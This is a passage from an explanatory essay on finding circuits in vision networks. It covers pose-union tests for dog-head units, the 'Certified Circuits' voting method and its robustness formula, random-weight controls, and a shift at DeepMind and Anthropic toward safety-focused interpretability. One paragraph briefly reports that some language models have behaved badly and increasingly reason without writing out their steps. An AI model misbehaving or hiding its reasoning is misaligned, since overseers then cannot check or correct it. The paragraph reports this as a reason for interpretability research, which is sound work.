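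Comparing each view with a headless version, such as the same dog with a furry ball in place of its head, works better. The tester runs three searches, one each for left profiles, right profiles and front views, with the unit's activation as the quantity to explain. If the unit computes a union over cases, the circuits should differ in earlier layers and merge at or just before the unit. If all three circuits are the same from the start, the unit probably responds to something visible from every side, such as fur. The tester can then run the left-profile circuit on right profiles, where its faithfulness should be low if the union is real.

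We can learn about heads from this search only if its nodes are channels or learned features. The search should also keep negative scores and positions, which some published methods discard. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, combines thirteen discovery algorithms in one workflow with six diagnostic tests and matched baselines, so trying several algorithms on one task should now take less work.

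### When the example images change

A circuit may also depend on which photographs the researcher chose. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out that swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can change the discovered circuit unpredictably. A circuit found with photographs of crocodiles on land may do badly on crocodiles in water or from unusual angles.

Their remedy works with any discovery algorithm. It deletes each example image with a fixed probability *p*, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this many times. Each component, such as a channel, gets a vote every time a search includes it. If its share of votes is above a threshold τ, it is certified as part of the circuit. If the share is below 1 − τ, it is certified as outside. In between, the method abstains and leaves the component out. The guarantee is that, with high confidence, certified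 decisions stay the same after any *r* insertions, deletions or substitutions of example images, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The formula holds because an edited image can affect a search only if it isn't deleted. All *r* edited images are deleted together with probability p^r, and then the edits have no effect on the search. A component's share of votes can therefore change by at most 1 − p^r. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, *r* is 5, so a share above 95% can fall by at most 41 percentage points, which still leaves a majority. But each search then uses only a tenth of the images on average. If p is lowered to 0.5 with the same threshold, *r* falls to 0, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one edited image.

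Anani and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and a ViT-B, using ImageNet and four sets of unusual or altered images. Accuracy on the unusual images rose by up to 56%, and the circuits had up to 41% fewer neurons. The circuit for "African crocodile" kept neurons for teeth and dropped one for birds.

The guarantee covers only small changes to the set of examples. It doesn't ensure that the circuit is faithful, that its labels are right, or that it would stay the same if most of the photographs changed. The method can also leave out detectors for rare poses. Suppose 5 of 100 dog photographs show right profiles, and the search includes the right-facing detector whenever at least one of them is present. With p = 0.9, all five are missing from 59% of the searches, so the detector gets only 41% of the votes and is left out, even though it is a real part of the circuit. To avoid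 this, the tester can certify a circuit for each pose separately, with enough photographs of each.

A stable circuit could still be an artefact of the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. For a dog-head circuit, a matching control that takes little effort is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and check whether the result looks any worse.

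### The retreat from full reverse engineering

Since 2020, two of the largest research groups have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they were turning from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions they could measure. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where Olah did his later work on circuits. The team's main aim had been to break models down into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour, but it now gives priority to work that should help with safety within about 18 months.

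Several of Lindsey's reasons are about large language models. These models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and some have behaved badly in ways that need investigating now. Those concerns have little bearing on whether one dog-head unit in a vision network has an understandable circuit, or whether such circuits could add up to a full explanation of the network.

Cammarata, one of the original researchers, has become more optimistic. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that much of the evidence for superposition was misread, including the car detector in mixed4c whose signal spreads into dog units. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah, now says that the spread was ordinary generalisation and that no later unit reads the combination back out. The paper attributes InceptionV1's confusing last layers to flaws in its architecture. It reports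 that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret in an improved version with the same size and training data, and that versions across a 300-fold range of sizes remain broadly readable.

If this is right, it would support the scaling claim more than any search algorithm would, because people could read the units and weights directly instead of training autoencoders first. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on judgements about what counts as one thing. He also works at Goodfire, whose business is interpretability. The disagreement about the car circuit is easy to investigate by looking for units in mixed4e that respond to cars and depend on that combination of dog units.

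### What automation does for the scaling claim

An automated search can find a small, faithful circuit in a ViT in seconds, and some of these circuits contain recognisable parts. The networks in these vision studies are still modest in size, mostly ViT-B models and ResNets with up to 101 layers, so the results provide little evidence about the largest current models.

These searches also support a different claim from the one made in 2020, which was that arguments from weights would stay easy while tests with images became laborious. They all run on images and score pathways by their activations, so a pathway that no example activates will probably get no score. Someone reading the weights into 4b:418 can find its right-facing input without ever showing the network a right-facing dog, but an automated search run without such images would usually miss it. To search for a pose-invariant head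 detector, someone still has to collect images of heads at known angles beforehand and check the labels of whatever the search returns.
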